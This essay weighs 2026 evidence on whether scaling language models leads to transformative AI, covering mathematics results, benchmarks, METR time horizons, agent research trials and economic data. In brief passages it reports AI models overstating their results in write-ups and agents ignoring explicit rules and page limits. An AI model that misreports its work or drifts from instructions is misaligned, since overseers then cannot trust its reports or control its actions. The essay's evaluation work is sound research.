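By September 2026, OpenAI's systems had disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture and solved the Navier–Stokes problem. Their Navier–Stokes proof shows that the equations can produce infinite speeds when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. In November, Tristan Buckmaster and the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge proved, with heavy help from AI, that this can also happen without an outside force. On November 20, Alpöge and Claude also proved the Riemann hypothesis, which describes how prime numbers are distributed. Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He’s Solved the Riemann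 Hypothesis Using Claude* that the proof is more than 250,000 pages long and that Alpöge released millions of lines of computer-checkable code.

The largest batch came on October 6, when OpenAI released papers on 372 open problems. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, give the details needed to judge it:

- OpenAI had tried about 4,000 problems, so the model got somewhere on roughly 9% of them.
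- It fully solved 63% of the 372 and solved special cases of another 27%.
- For 42%, it produced a complete proof that a computer can check.
- OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs within days and repaired 14 more.
- An average result took about three hours of ordinary computation, at a cost of very roughly $100 to $1,000.

A skeptic could argue that AI succeeds mainly by searching quickly for counterexamples, since one counterexample disproves a general claim, while a proof has to cover every case. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) tested this idea. It ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and counted 32 of the top 100 as resolved in six months. That is more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025, and the previous record for a single year was four.

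Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. Leech and colleagues found nearly the same share in OpenAI's October release (78 of 372 results, or 21%). AI therefore doesn't seem to depend on counterexamples any more than mathematicians do.

**Whether the ideas are new.** The October release included a partial step toward the Riemann hypothesis that number theorists had thought out of reach. Leech and colleagues quote an assessment that its originality was "nothing much", and the paper reporting it presents the contribution as making two existing methods work together. But in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Roman Sauer called the model's solutions to two other problems "deeply creative". The model had used a favorite trick of his on both problems,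 which he thought could hardly be further apart.

Both cases involve recombining known methods. Sauer also repeats the common view that mathematicians have only a few tricks that they reuse. If combining distant ideas counts as originality in people, it should count in AI too. A skeptic can apply a stricter test and require a new concept that reorganizes a field, but most working mathematicians would fail that test too.

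Some of the strongest testimony comes from critics of AI companies' behavior. In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, Tao (2026) published a declaration in which 25 winners of the Fields Medal, a top prize in mathematics, criticized the companies but accepted that language models can now solve major open problems in many fields.

Critics now focus mostly on understanding. DeMillo and Lipton (2026) argue in *The Industrialization of Noise* that a proof becomes knowledge only after people have read, criticized and used it, and that hundreds of unreadable proofs use up the attention this requires. Bessis (2026) similarly argues in *The fall of the theorem economy* that mathematics exists to produce understanding and that theorems are only a means to it. Both arguments are about the purpose of mathematics, and they would count against the current paradigm only if AI also turned out to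 be unable to develop and explain theories.

A panel could test that over the next few years by counting how many human papers use each new method from AI proofs within two years, leaving aside papers that use only the results. It could do the same count for human proofs of similar importance. The panel would also need a record of who contributed what, since Alpöge worked with Claude and outsiders can't tell whose ideas mattered most.

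### From checkable problems to others

The scaling view is correct only if the methods that work in mathematics also work in fields where grading is slow, expensive or a matter of judgment.

Models' skill at solving hard problems with known answers has already carried over to having new insights, and this happened faster than Todd expected. Models have also done well when people grade their proofs. Johnson's *For centuries, math has been a human endeavor* describes the second round of First Proof, in which 30 mathematicians graded AI answers to ten difficult problems. Seven of the ten received a passing answer from at least one of the four AI systems. But mathematicians largely agree on what a correct proof is, so having them grade proofs is only a short step away from automatic checking.

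Software security is further away, because a computer can confirm that a flaw exists but not how much it matters. *Q* (2026), an analysis of how much discovery has accelerated, found that reports of flaws rose sharply in 2026, but reports in the more severe categories accelerated less. The number of flaws that attackers exploit grew much more slowly than the number of known flaws. AI may therefore be increasing the number of discoveries faster than their importance.

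Something similar could be true of mathematics. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) says he knows of no direct practical uses for any of the October results, though he expects some once people understand the ideas. Pure mathematics has often taken decades to become useful, so this is weak evidence either way.

A better test would compare checkable and uncheckable work of the same difficulty. An organizer could collect pairs of projects that take skilled people about equally long, such as proving a lemma and planning a biology experiment, or fixing a bug and deciding which feature to build. Experts would grade the answers without knowing their source. The organizer would then measure the gap between AI's results on the checkable and uncheckable projects in each pair, and repeat this with each new generation of models. If the scaling view is right, the gap should shrink. Marcus, who suspects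 that AI does best where answers can be checked, should expect it to persist.

### Learning after release

Richard Sutton's main objection is that language models stop learning once training ends. No agreed test of this exists, but ARC-AGI-3 results offer a hint. In the standard setup, a model has to rely on its own notes, much as a model with fixed parameters would in a long job. GPT-6.2 Astra scored about 30 points lower in this setup than in an adapted one with fuller memory, so its notes are evidently a poor substitute for that memory, even within a single game. But the adapted setup fixed the problem without changing any parameters, which counts against the idea that a model must change its parameters to learn within a game.

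The games are too short to test whether learning builds up over months. A fuller test could turn Ana and Tom's question about an unfamiliar office job into an experiment. The organizers would invent a company, with its own products, software and rules, so that nothing about it could be in the training data, and compare four kinds of worker there over six months:

- a model that starts fresh every day
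- the same model with a notebook that it maintains itself
- the same model, retrained every month on its own work
- newly hired people

Halfway through, the company would change a third of its procedures, to see whether each worker can drop old habits. At the end, everyone would repeat a set of older, unrelated tasks, which would reveal catastrophic forgetting. The main result is the share of human improvement that the AI achieves:

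L = (AI's final score − AI's first score) / (people's final score − people's first score)

Suppose people go from 40 to 80 points and the model with a notebook goes from 60 to 70. Then L = 10/40 = 0.25. The model was better than people on the first day, but it improved only a quarter as much on the job and ended up behind. The tasks must be hard enough that nobody gets near the maximum score, since a worker who starts near the top has little room to improve.

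If the notebook gives an L close to 1, fixed parameters are not the obstacle that Sutton believes they are. If only monthly retraining gives an L close to 1, the current paradigm can probably be extended to cover the gap. If neither does, Sutton's case becomes much stronger. Even if developers release a better model before the six months are up, as a defender of scaling might argue they will, the new model wouldn't know the company's private procedures either.

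### Learning from little data

Chollet and Ilya Sutskever have both stressed that people learn from far fewer examples than AI does. The claim has two versions, which need different tests.

One version concerns how much experience a trained system needs to learn something new. The best 2026 test is again ARC-AGI-3, because it counts every action a player takes in an unfamiliar game. GPT-6 Astra in the adapted setup used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize had expected AI to need many more actions than people, even when it could finish the games.

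The human figures come from about 500 members of the public, whom ARC Prize didn't select for skill at puzzles. The median covers only the people who completed a level, which makes people look more efficient than they were. But ARC Prize paid participants for their time and for each game they completed, which gave them little reason to save actions. Some may have clicked around freely when they could have stopped to think, making people look less efficient than they can be. A rerun that paid people to use as few actions as possible would show how much the incentive matters.

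Although Astra used experience efficiently, it was very expensive. Its best standard run cost about $26,000, while people received about $13 for each game they attempted, before bonuses.

The other version of the claim is about all the data a system has learned from. A language model is trained on trillions of words, while a child hears perhaps a hundred million by the early teens. The BabyLM Challenge, a contest for researchers, tests this version by limiting training to about as many words as the child hears. Under that limit, current methods would almost certainly do worse than people if the contest covered all human abilities.

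That loss may not matter much in the paradigm dispute, because developers can pretrain a model once, however inefficiently, and then run millions of copies of it. It would matter in fields where the data don't yet exist and are slow to collect, such as those that rely on experiments on living animals. A useful test would therefore give a trained model and a group of graduate students the same small set of unpublished laboratory results and ask both to predict the next ones.

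### The physical world

Yann LeCun expects language models to fail at physical tasks because they lack a reliable model of cause and effect. In the most recent robotics result favoring a leading language model, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 41% on the Ember-0 benchmark. Mowshowitz notes that the previous best was 20% and concludes that robotics is "quickly falling to the bitter lesson". In his 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson", Sutton argued that general methods with more computation tend to beat methods built on human knowledge.

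The result supports both sides to some extent. A system that fails 59% of the time can't yet run a household, as LeCun would expect. But he also called language models a dead end, and the doubling of the best score is evidence against that. Another gain of the same size on the log-odds scale would bring the score to about 66%.

Robots can fail because of weak hands as well as poor understanding, so it helps to test the two separately. *IntPhys 2* (Bordes, Garrido and colleagues, 2025), from Meta, where LeCun then worked, tests understanding alone. In its videos, objects either behave normally or do something impossible, such as vanish behind a screen. People could almost always tell which videos were impossible, while most models of that time did no better than chance. Someone should repeat the test with the models of late 2026.

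No agreed test of household work exists, but LeCun's example suggests one. Organizers could choose fifty homes that no developer has seen and ten chores that a ten-year-old can do, such as clearing a table or sorting laundry. Each robot would get one tour of each home. A person would first try the chores by steering the same robot remotely. The organizers would drop any chore the person couldn't do, because the robot's body would be the obstacle. Nobody could steer the robot during the test.

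The organizers would run language-model systems alongside systems like LeCun's joint-embedding architecture. If the language-model systems did as well as ten-year-olds, his main objection would fail. If only his kind of system did, he would be right about what language models are missing. The two sides should agree on how to count hybrid systems before they see which system is ahead.

### Reliability on ordinary tasks

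Marcus has argued for years that language models are too unreliable for everyday use. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, which tests research-level mathematics, but only 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of everyday computer work. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% on OSWorld 2.0.

Mowshowitz describes the same unevenness in GPT-6.2 Astra, which he says can solve extremely hard problems but often fails to grasp what the user wanted. He also quotes a work test on which the model scored 37.6% for behavior such as asking permission before acting and keeping personal data private, up from a previous best of 9.3%. The score has improved, but it is still lower than an employer would accept from a person.

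An average score doesn't show whether a system fails at the same tasks every time or fails unpredictably, and the difference matters a great deal to users. If Astra always succeeds at the same 73% of tasks, people can learn which jobs to give it. If it has a 73% chance at every task, it completes five in a row only about 20% of the time, and users have to check everything. A tester has to run each task several times to tell these cases apart.

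High reliability also takes a lot of testing to establish. If a system makes no mistakes in n independent trials, we can be 95% confident that its error rate is below about 3/n. Showing that it fails less than once in a thousand attempts therefore takes about 3,000 trials in a row without a mistake. Most benchmarks have far too few tasks for this.

A suitable test could have the system attempt 300 routine jobs, such as booking a flight, filing an expense claim or rescheduling an appointment, ten times each on live websites. The organizers would report the share of jobs the system gets right all ten times, next to the same figure for office workers. They would record serious mistakes separately, because sending a payment to the wrong person is worse than giving up.

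The two sides should disagree about how the failure rate on OSWorld 2.0 changes with each new model. It fell by a fifth between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, from 34.3% to 27.4%. If each new model cut it by another fifth, it would take about 15 more models to get below 1%. Two models aren't enough to establish a trend, but a defender of scaling should be willing to predict much faster progress than that, and a skeptic should be willing to predict that the failure rate will level off well above 1%.

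### Results and expectations

Since neither side recorded probabilities for most of these tests, the last column relies on their general arguments and public statements.

| Alleged limit | Test | Result by December 2026 | Which view expected it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long chains of exact reasoning (Apple researchers) | Tower of Hanoi | Models failed by ten disks in 2025, but a system of voting models later solved twenty | Skeptics expected the failure, and the scaling view expected better software to help |
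| Unfamiliar problems (Chollet) | ARC-AGI-3 | From under 1% to 70.3% (standard) or 100% (adapted) in eight months | The scaling view, though Marcus claims credit for the symbolic models |
| Original ideas (many skeptics) | Famous open problems in mathematics | 32 of the top 100 resolved in six months | The scaling view, though few of its defenders expected it so soon |
| Success only where answers are checkable (Marcus) | No agreed test | Much stronger in mathematics than in office work | Skeptics so far, though many defenders of scaling also expected uneven progress |
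| Learning after release (Sutton) | No agreed test | A model's own notes work much worse than a fuller memory in ARC-AGI-3 | Unclear |
| Learning from little data (Chollet, Sutskever) | Number of actions in ARC-AGI-3 | Fewer than the median person on 96% of levels | The scaling view |
| Understanding the physical world (LeCun) | Ember-0 | 41%, up from 20% | Skeptics expected the low level, and the scaling view expected the rise |
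| Reliability on ordinary tasks (Marcus) | OSWorld 2.0 | 72.6%, up from 65.7% | Skeptics so far |

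## Measuring progress in long tasks, AI research and the economy

Tests of particular limits show what AI can do with a puzzle, a proof or an hour of office work, but a system that transformed science or the economy would also have to carry out long projects. The scenario in *AI 2027* depends above all on AI's ability to do AI research. Evaluators have measured progress toward that ability by timing tasks and by giving AI real research questions, while economists look for AI's effects in revenue and productivity.

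### How METR measures a time horizon

METR publishes the best-known measure of progress on long tasks, the time horizon. An AI's time horizon is how long skilled people take to do the tasks that the AI completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. It describes how hard the tasks are, not how long the AI works on them. AI is typically several times faster than people on the tasks it completes.

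METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays professionals to attempt tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. An AI agent then makes six attempts at each task, and METR fits a curve to the results. It can be written as:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here t is how long the task takes a person, h is the 50% horizon, and β describes how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. Success is 80% when t is h × (1/4)^(1/β), so if β is 1, the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon.

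An AI with a two-hour horizon may succeed consistently at some two-hour tasks and fail consistently at others, rather than having an even chance at each. GPT-5's horizon was about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

The best models had a horizon of about an hour in March 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) gives METR's latest figures. By November 2026, public models had horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months.

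The growth rate is more reliable than the horizons themselves. When METR (2026) revised its task set in January, it had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 longest tasks and estimated the rest. Claude Opus 4.6 then nearly exhausted that set. METR put the model's horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed the data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. ErnestScribbler couldn't test whether METR had used stronger professionals on the harder tasks. If it had, those tasks would look shorter than they are, and AI's horizon would be growing faster than the chart shows.

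### Extrapolating the trend

If the horizon keeps doubling every d months, the number of months until it reaches G hours is:

months = d × log₂(G / 27)

A month of full-time work is about 167 hours, or 2.6 doublings from 27 hours. A year is about 2,000 hours, or 6.2 doublings.

| Goal | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 7 months, as in 2019–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| One month of work | September 2027 | June 2028 |
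| One year of work | October 2028 | July 2030 |

If the true horizon today is 2.3 times shorter than METR's estimate, the dates in the middle column become only about four months later. Returning to the older doubling time would delay the year-long goal by 21 months. Disputing the doubling time is therefore a stronger challenge to the extrapolation than disputing today's horizon.

Such a calculation can quickly look wrong. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra extended the long-run trend from the best measured horizon, about five hours, to somewhat under 20 hours by the end of the year. Cotra raised this to a median of 24 hours in case progress had sped up. Within weeks, Opus 4.6's horizon was estimated at 12 hours, and Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, called the forecast much too conservative. METR's November figure of 27 hours is fairly close to Cotra's median, although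 it comes from a different set of tasks.

### The assumption a skeptic rejects

A skeptic of current AI paradigms can accept METR's measurements, and even the dates in the table, without expecting transformative AI. The extrapolation implies transformative AI only if checkable software tasks are representative of other kinds of work, which skeptics deny.

METR acknowledges this weakness. Its tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and answers that a program can grade. Agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when METR judged their work as a whole instead of running automatic tests. METR expects horizons for different kinds of valuable work to vary by several orders of magnitude.

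Developers can also train models for the tasks. According to *How to game the METR plot*, 14 tasks of a few hours each had a large influence on the older chart. Most tasks of that length were hacking contests or machine-learning engineering, and companies openly try to improve their models' performance on both.

METR's November update included tasks that require judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models designed new tests of AI for METR's researchers, who considered none of the tests useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results show models lagging on hard-to-score tasks, but Kinniment and colleagues found that they were improving on those tasks too.

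Data from inside AI companies give a better idea of how large the lag is. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents complete 46% of research tasks that take two to four hours. They complete 79% of checks on training runs but fail 75% of complex coding tasks for the software that runs OpenAI's models. The 46% success rate suggests a 50% horizon of somewhat under three hours, roughly a tenth of METR's 27 hours.

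*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) finds a much bigger difference at 80% success. Naam estimated METR horizons from models' scores on an index of many benchmarks. For the same models, these estimates were 33 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times Google's. The estimate for the best model of September 2026 was 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's figure, which must therefore be about 12 minutes.

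The ratio of 133 is probably too high. METR measured a time horizon of 27 hours in November at 50% success, so the horizon at 80% success must be shorter. If β is 1, the 80% horizon is about 7 hours, or 34 times OpenAI's 12 minutes.

Faulty tasks could explain part of the remaining gap, an objection Naam discusses. If 15% of OpenAI's internal tasks were impossible because the instructions were wrong or the idea didn't work, an agent would need to succeed at 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. With β at 1, its measured horizon would then be a quarter of the true one.

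A fixed gap also amounts to only a limited delay. If time horizons on messy work are 33 times shorter than on METR's tasks but grow at the same rate, they are five doublings, or about 18 months, behind. Naam's more serious claim is that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts imply. If that continues, progress on checkable tasks is carrying over to messy work at a much slower pace. However, researchers may give agents harder work as the agents improve, which would hide some of the progress. OpenAI could check by having every new model attempt a fixed sample of its June tasks.

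### Two unpublished research questions

The group CRUX has directly tested whether AI can do AI research. CRUX runs open-world evaluations, in which an agent attempts a long, realistic task and people study a few runs in detail. Its core team includes Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of *AI as Normal Technology*, and its collaborators include staff of the UK government's AI Security Institute. In an earlier CRUX test, an agent built and released an iPhone app on its own.

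Other groups had submitted AI-written papers to conferences, but acceptance is partly luck. When the AI conference NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers, it found that a rerun would reject about half of the accepted ones. A developer can also submit many papers and mention only the successes. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes an alternative called a shadow evaluation. An agent gets the central question of a good paper that isn't public yet, and the people who wrote that paper grade the agent's answer.

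CRUX used two papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026. One was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was about how to detect when the data given to a model that works on tables has changed in character. For each paper's question, Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 to spend on running AI models, rented graphics processors and access to the web. It could also ask several AI reviewers for criticism.

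The agents did essentially all of the engineering. They read the literature, repaired crashing machines, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers, though people had to fix one bug in the agent software. The human experts gave the first paper 2 out of 6, a rejection, and the second 1 out of 6, a strong rejection. Kirgis and colleagues identify five ways the agents failed:

- **Poor judgment about what is publishable.** The agents tested ideas on small, hand-picked or artificial data and presented weak negative results as findings.
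- **Uncreative responses to problems.** Their first hypotheses resembled the human researchers' own. But when reviewers criticized the results, the agents mostly added caveats and narrowed their claims.
- **Failure to start over.** One agent rejected six approaches within 14 hours and never returned to the search, with about 110 hours left.
- **Poor use of resources.** Both left more than half of their money for AI models unspent.
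- **Drifting from instructions.** They ignored rules about how long to explore and how long the paper could be. Both papers broke the conference's nine-page limit.

The team repeated the second question with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own agent software and saw most of the same failures. This agent had the opposite budget problem, because it spent its $3,000 in about two days with nearly 100 hours left.

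Kirgis and colleagues discuss their possible biases at length. Some of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself into superintelligence, and they acknowledge that this could have affected how they designed the study and interpreted the results. They chose the papers and described the main failures as a lack of judgment and creativity, though some collaborators thought the agents had reasoned badly or become stuck on an early idea. The graders were also collaborators on the study, knew that AI had written the papers, and had already answered the questions in their own way. The team released the reviews and logs so that others could check their interpretation, leaving out material that would reveal the paper that was still unpublished.

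Bias is unlikely to explain such low scores, since the AI reviewers raised many of the same objections. Having only two papers is a bigger limitation. Before the runs, twelve collaborators gave a median 30% chance that a paper would earn at least a weak acceptance. If that was the true chance for each paper, both would fail 49% of the time. The result is stronger evidence against the expectation that the agents would succeed, since at a 90% chance per paper, both would fail only 1% of the time.

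The collaborators had been too pessimistic about the engineering. Nine of the 11 who answered had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix.

### Research with and without a fixed target

Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026) was easier to score. It tested whether two models could match a recent human training method they had never seen. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models' write-ups overstated their results.

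The 2% may be a poor measure of what Anthropic can build. Kirgis and colleagues note that Anthropic deliberately limited Fable 5's abilities in advanced AI research. Two newer models did better in Epoch's test, but they already had information about the human method, so we can't tell from their scores whether they would have invented it.

The following month, Epoch AI published *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, which tested six recent models on tasks from Epoch's own work. No model met the standard Epoch expects of its staff on any task. When people graded the work against that standard, Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, although the two are roughly tied on Epoch's benchmark index. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the main findings, much as the agents had in the CRUX study.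 They also preferred their own work to better work by people, which would make it hard for them to correct their own mistakes.

But AI can already beat experienced researchers when it has a measurable target. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues, August 2026), AI agents at Anthropic tried to reduce ten measurable failures, such as deception and flattery, in small open models. The agents' best methods worked better than ideas from 28 experienced researchers.

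These results are consistent with each other. In the Anthropic study, the agents could see from a score whether each attempt had helped, so they could keep trying until something worked. The CRUX agents had to decide for themselves which evidence would answer the question and when to give up on an idea. Epoch's October test falls between the two because it had a measurable goal but required a new method to reach it.

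How much this matters depends on how much AI research has a measurable target, which Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know. If AI does a share m of the work k times as fast, and people do the rest at their usual speed, the whole project speeds up by:

1 / (1 − m + m / k)

| Share of research that AI can do | Speedup if AI does it 10 times as fast | Speedup if AI does it instantly |
|---|---|---|
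| 50% | 1.8 | 2 |
| 80% | 3.6 | 5 |
| 95% | 6.9 | 20 |

A paradigm skeptic and a defender of scaling could agree about every result so far and still disagree about which row describes AI research. They could find out by having outside researchers judge how many projects in a random sample of a company's past research had a target that a program could score.

### How much AI is speeding up AI research

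The companies' own experience suggests that the measurable part is large. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI said it had built an automated "research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It aims to have an automated researcher by March 2028. People still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue. OpenAI expects overall progress to grow more slowly than the amount of code its researchers write or the number of experiments they run.

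METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that progress at Anthropic was about twice as fast as before. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that researchers must be working much more than twice as fast to produce that speedup.

AI progress comes from both better algorithms and more computation. Suppose each contributes 1 unit of progress a year. If total progress doubles from 2 units to 4 while computation still adds 1, algorithms must add 3, so they are improving three times as fast as before.

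Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' labor and computation for experiments. Cotra assumes that the two are about equally important, so that progress in algorithms grows with the square root of labor. Tripling progress without more computation would then take nine times as much labor. Because ideas also get harder to find, Cotra's final estimate is about ten times as much.

Each step makes uncertainty in the first number larger. METR's range for the overall speedup was roughly 1.3 to 3.

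| Overall progress | Progress in algorithms | Researchers' labor |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times as fast | 1.6 times | 2.6 times |
| 2 times as fast | 3 times | 9 times |
| 3 times as fast | 5 times | 25 times |

The last two columns assume that AI caused all of the acceleration and leave out the growing difficulty of finding ideas. Anthropic staff informally report that AI makes them about 12 times as productive, which is close to Cotra's figure of ten but doesn't strongly confirm it. METR (2026), reviewing an earlier Anthropic risk report, criticized its staff survey for its small sample, coarse questions and framing, and noted that people struggle to answer such questions accurately.

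Outsiders can't check most of the case for a doubling because Anthropic removed more than half of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said the evidence could help other developers.

Cotra's estimate is compatible with the CRUX results. By the formula above, a tenfold speedup requires AI to take over at least 90% of researchers' work, but people could still do the other 10%, choosing questions and recognizing dead ends. AI systems built under the current paradigm could then greatly speed up AI research without being able to do all of it. Full automation, and the feedback loop that *AI 2027* predicts from it, would require the kind of judgment that the CRUX agents lacked.

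### Why new data may not settle the argument

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) examined this problem in *When AI Builds AI* (January 2026), a report on its July 2025 workshop, where members of the two camps also looked for near-term disagreements. Participants disagreed about how far automation of AI research would go, largely because they made different assumptions about how that research works.

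Those who expected very fast progress assumed that AI would eventually take over nearly every part of the work, and that each improvement would help produce the next. Those who expected a plateau assumed that some parts would stay hard to automate and slow down the rest, or that further improvements would become too hard to find.

CSET warns that new data may not settle the dispute, because opposing assumptions can explain the same early events. Suppose one person expects AI to take over 99% of the research and another expects it to stop at 90%. Both predict that the share will pass 50%, then 70%, then 85%, and that research will speed up as it does. Their forecasts differ only beyond 90%, where the largest possible speedup rises from 10 times toward 100, and by then there may be little time left to act on the answer.

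*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) highlights that METR found no bottleneck or sharply diminishing returns that would stop further acceleration at Anthropic. That rules out an early plateau there, but someone who expects a plateau at 90% wouldn't have predicted a bottleneck yet.

CSET recommends watching several indicators together, including how well AI does on AI research tasks, how much companies rely on it in their own research, how they divide money between staff and computation, and whether research is getting faster. Since the companies hold most of this information, CSET favors ways for them to share it.

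OpenAI has begun to publish some of it. Its November report, also titled *Research acceleration* (2026), covers spending on agents relative to the cost of human labor, how researchers divide their time, how many experiments they run, and how capable the resulting models are. Lines of code and numbers of experiments are the weakest of these indicators, because they would rise under either view. How researchers divide their time is more useful. It would support the plateau view if the share they spend on choosing problems and judging results grew and then stayed high as models improved, and the fast view if AI took over the judging as well.

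### Economic measures

Productivity, revenue and the share of work that uses AI all depend on adoption as well as capability, so they are a better test of the diffusion skeptics' view than of the paradigm skeptics'.

Productivity is the clearest example. By the end of 2025, AI assisted with 5.7% of work tasks, according to the figure Benjamin Todd used to grade a forecasting panel. The table shows how much total output per hour would rise for different shares of working time if AI sped up only the tasks people use it for.

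| Share of working time that uses AI | Gain if those tasks go twice as fast | Gain if they go 10 times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| 5.7% | 2.9% | 5.4% |
| 20% | 11% | 22% |
| 50% | 33% | 82% |

At the 2025 share, the difference between a useful assistant and one that works ten times as fast is 2.5 percentage points of output. Spread over several years, that difference would be very hard to detect in national statistics. Raising the share to 50% would make far more difference than any improvement in the AI.

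The US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* (November 2026) that output per hour had grown 2.1% in a year, at the low end of the range of annual growth rates over the past two years. This is evidence against the prediction that AI would have transformed the economy by now. It fits both diffusion skeptics' expectations and the view that today's AI can't do most jobs, so it hardly helps to choose between them.

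Another problem with using economic growth to measure AI progress is that building data centers adds to output even if nobody finds a good use for them. The US economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026, and Axios attributed an upward revision partly to AI investment (*U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*, November 2026).

Revenue is a better sign of usefulness, because customers pay for the results. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* reports that the combined revenue of leading AI companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an eightfold annual rate early in 2026. Todd argues that prices probably understate the value of AI, because competition from open models keeps them low.

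These growth rates imply very different revenues within three years. OpenAI and Anthropic together reached $100 billion in annualized revenue in July 2026. If that grew 3.2-fold a year, it would reach about $3.3 trillion in three years, or around 3% of today's world economy. If it grew 4.7-fold a year, it would reach about $10 trillion, or nearly a tenth. A diffusion skeptic should expect growth to slow well before then, so revenue over the next few years will be a test of that view.

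Revenue will test the paradigm skeptics less directly. AI that handles only checkable work could earn trillions of dollars without being able to choose a research question, and a system that could do both might earn little if regulators kept it out of hospitals and courts. Slowing revenue would be equally ambiguous unless someone also asked customers why they had stopped increasing their spending. If they say the AI made too many mistakes, that supports the paradigm skeptics. If they say they couldn't reorganize their work in time, that supports the diffusion skeptics.

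Adoption is least likely to be the obstacle inside the AI companies, whose staff understand the systems, have early access to them and can spend heavily on them. Udinmwen reports that some AI researchers use up to $23,000 worth of coding agents in a day. If these companies still need people for a particular kind of work after years of trying to automate it, the limits of the AI are a much better explanation than slow adoption.

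## Weighing the two views in one forecast

A forecaster who holds neither view has to turn conflicting evidence into one number. The usual method is to treat the scaling view and the paradigm skeptics' view as rival models, estimate the probability that each is correct, and average their forecasts, weighted by those probabilities.

### The procedure

1. Write each view as a model that predicts things people can observe. The forecaster has to say how likely a particular result is by a particular date if the view is right, ideally in numbers that its supporters accept.

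2. Set the prior odds, meaning how much more probable one view was than the other before the evidence came in. An organizer with test questions could start from the performance weights that Cooke's model gives each camp's experts. The prior has to leave out the evidence used in the next step. Someone who favors scaling because of the mathematics of 2026 would otherwise count that mathematics twice.

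3. List the evidence, including the disappointing results, and give each item a likelihood ratio. It is best to make the list before deciding which way each item points.

4. Discount any results that share a cause.

5. Multiply the prior odds by the ratios, convert the answer into weights, and average the two views' forecasts.

6. Write down what would reverse the result.

In a hypothetical case, the question is whether an AI system will pass the test of 200 sealed office projects by the end of 2031, and the prior odds are even.

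| Evidence | Chance under the scaling view | Chance under the skeptics' view | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI masters unfamiliar games | 60% | 20% | 3 |
| AI solves famous mathematics problems | 50% | 25% | 2 |
| AI agents fail at open-ended research | 40% | 80% | 1/2 |

If the three results are independent, the odds are 1 × 3 × 2 × 1/2 = 3 to 1 in favor of scaling, or 75%. If the first two share a cause and together count as a single factor of 3, the odds are 1.5 to 1, or 60%.

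Suppose the chance of passing the office test is 70% under the scaling view and 20% under the skeptics' view. The combined forecasts are then:

Independent evidence: 0.75 × 70% + 0.25 × 20% = 57.5%

Shared cause: 0.60 × 70% + 0.40 × 20% = 50%

The 70% and 20% should be the forecasts that supporters of each view would give today, after seeing the same three results. Their 2024 forecasts would not account for what those results imply about the office test itself.

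### How sensitive the answer is

Each row of this table changes one judgment and keeps the others as they were in the shared-cause case, where the forecast was 50%.

| Judgment | Less favorable | Forecast | More favorable | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior odds for scaling (1 to 1) | 1 to 4 | 34% | 4 to 1 | 63% |
| Games and mathematics together (3) | 2 | 45% | 6 | 57.5% |
| Failure at research (1/2) | 1/4 | 41% | 1 | 57.5% |
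| Chance of passing if scaling is right (70%) | 50% | 38% | 90% | 62% |
| Chance of passing if the skeptics are right (20%) | 5% | 44% | 40% | 58% |

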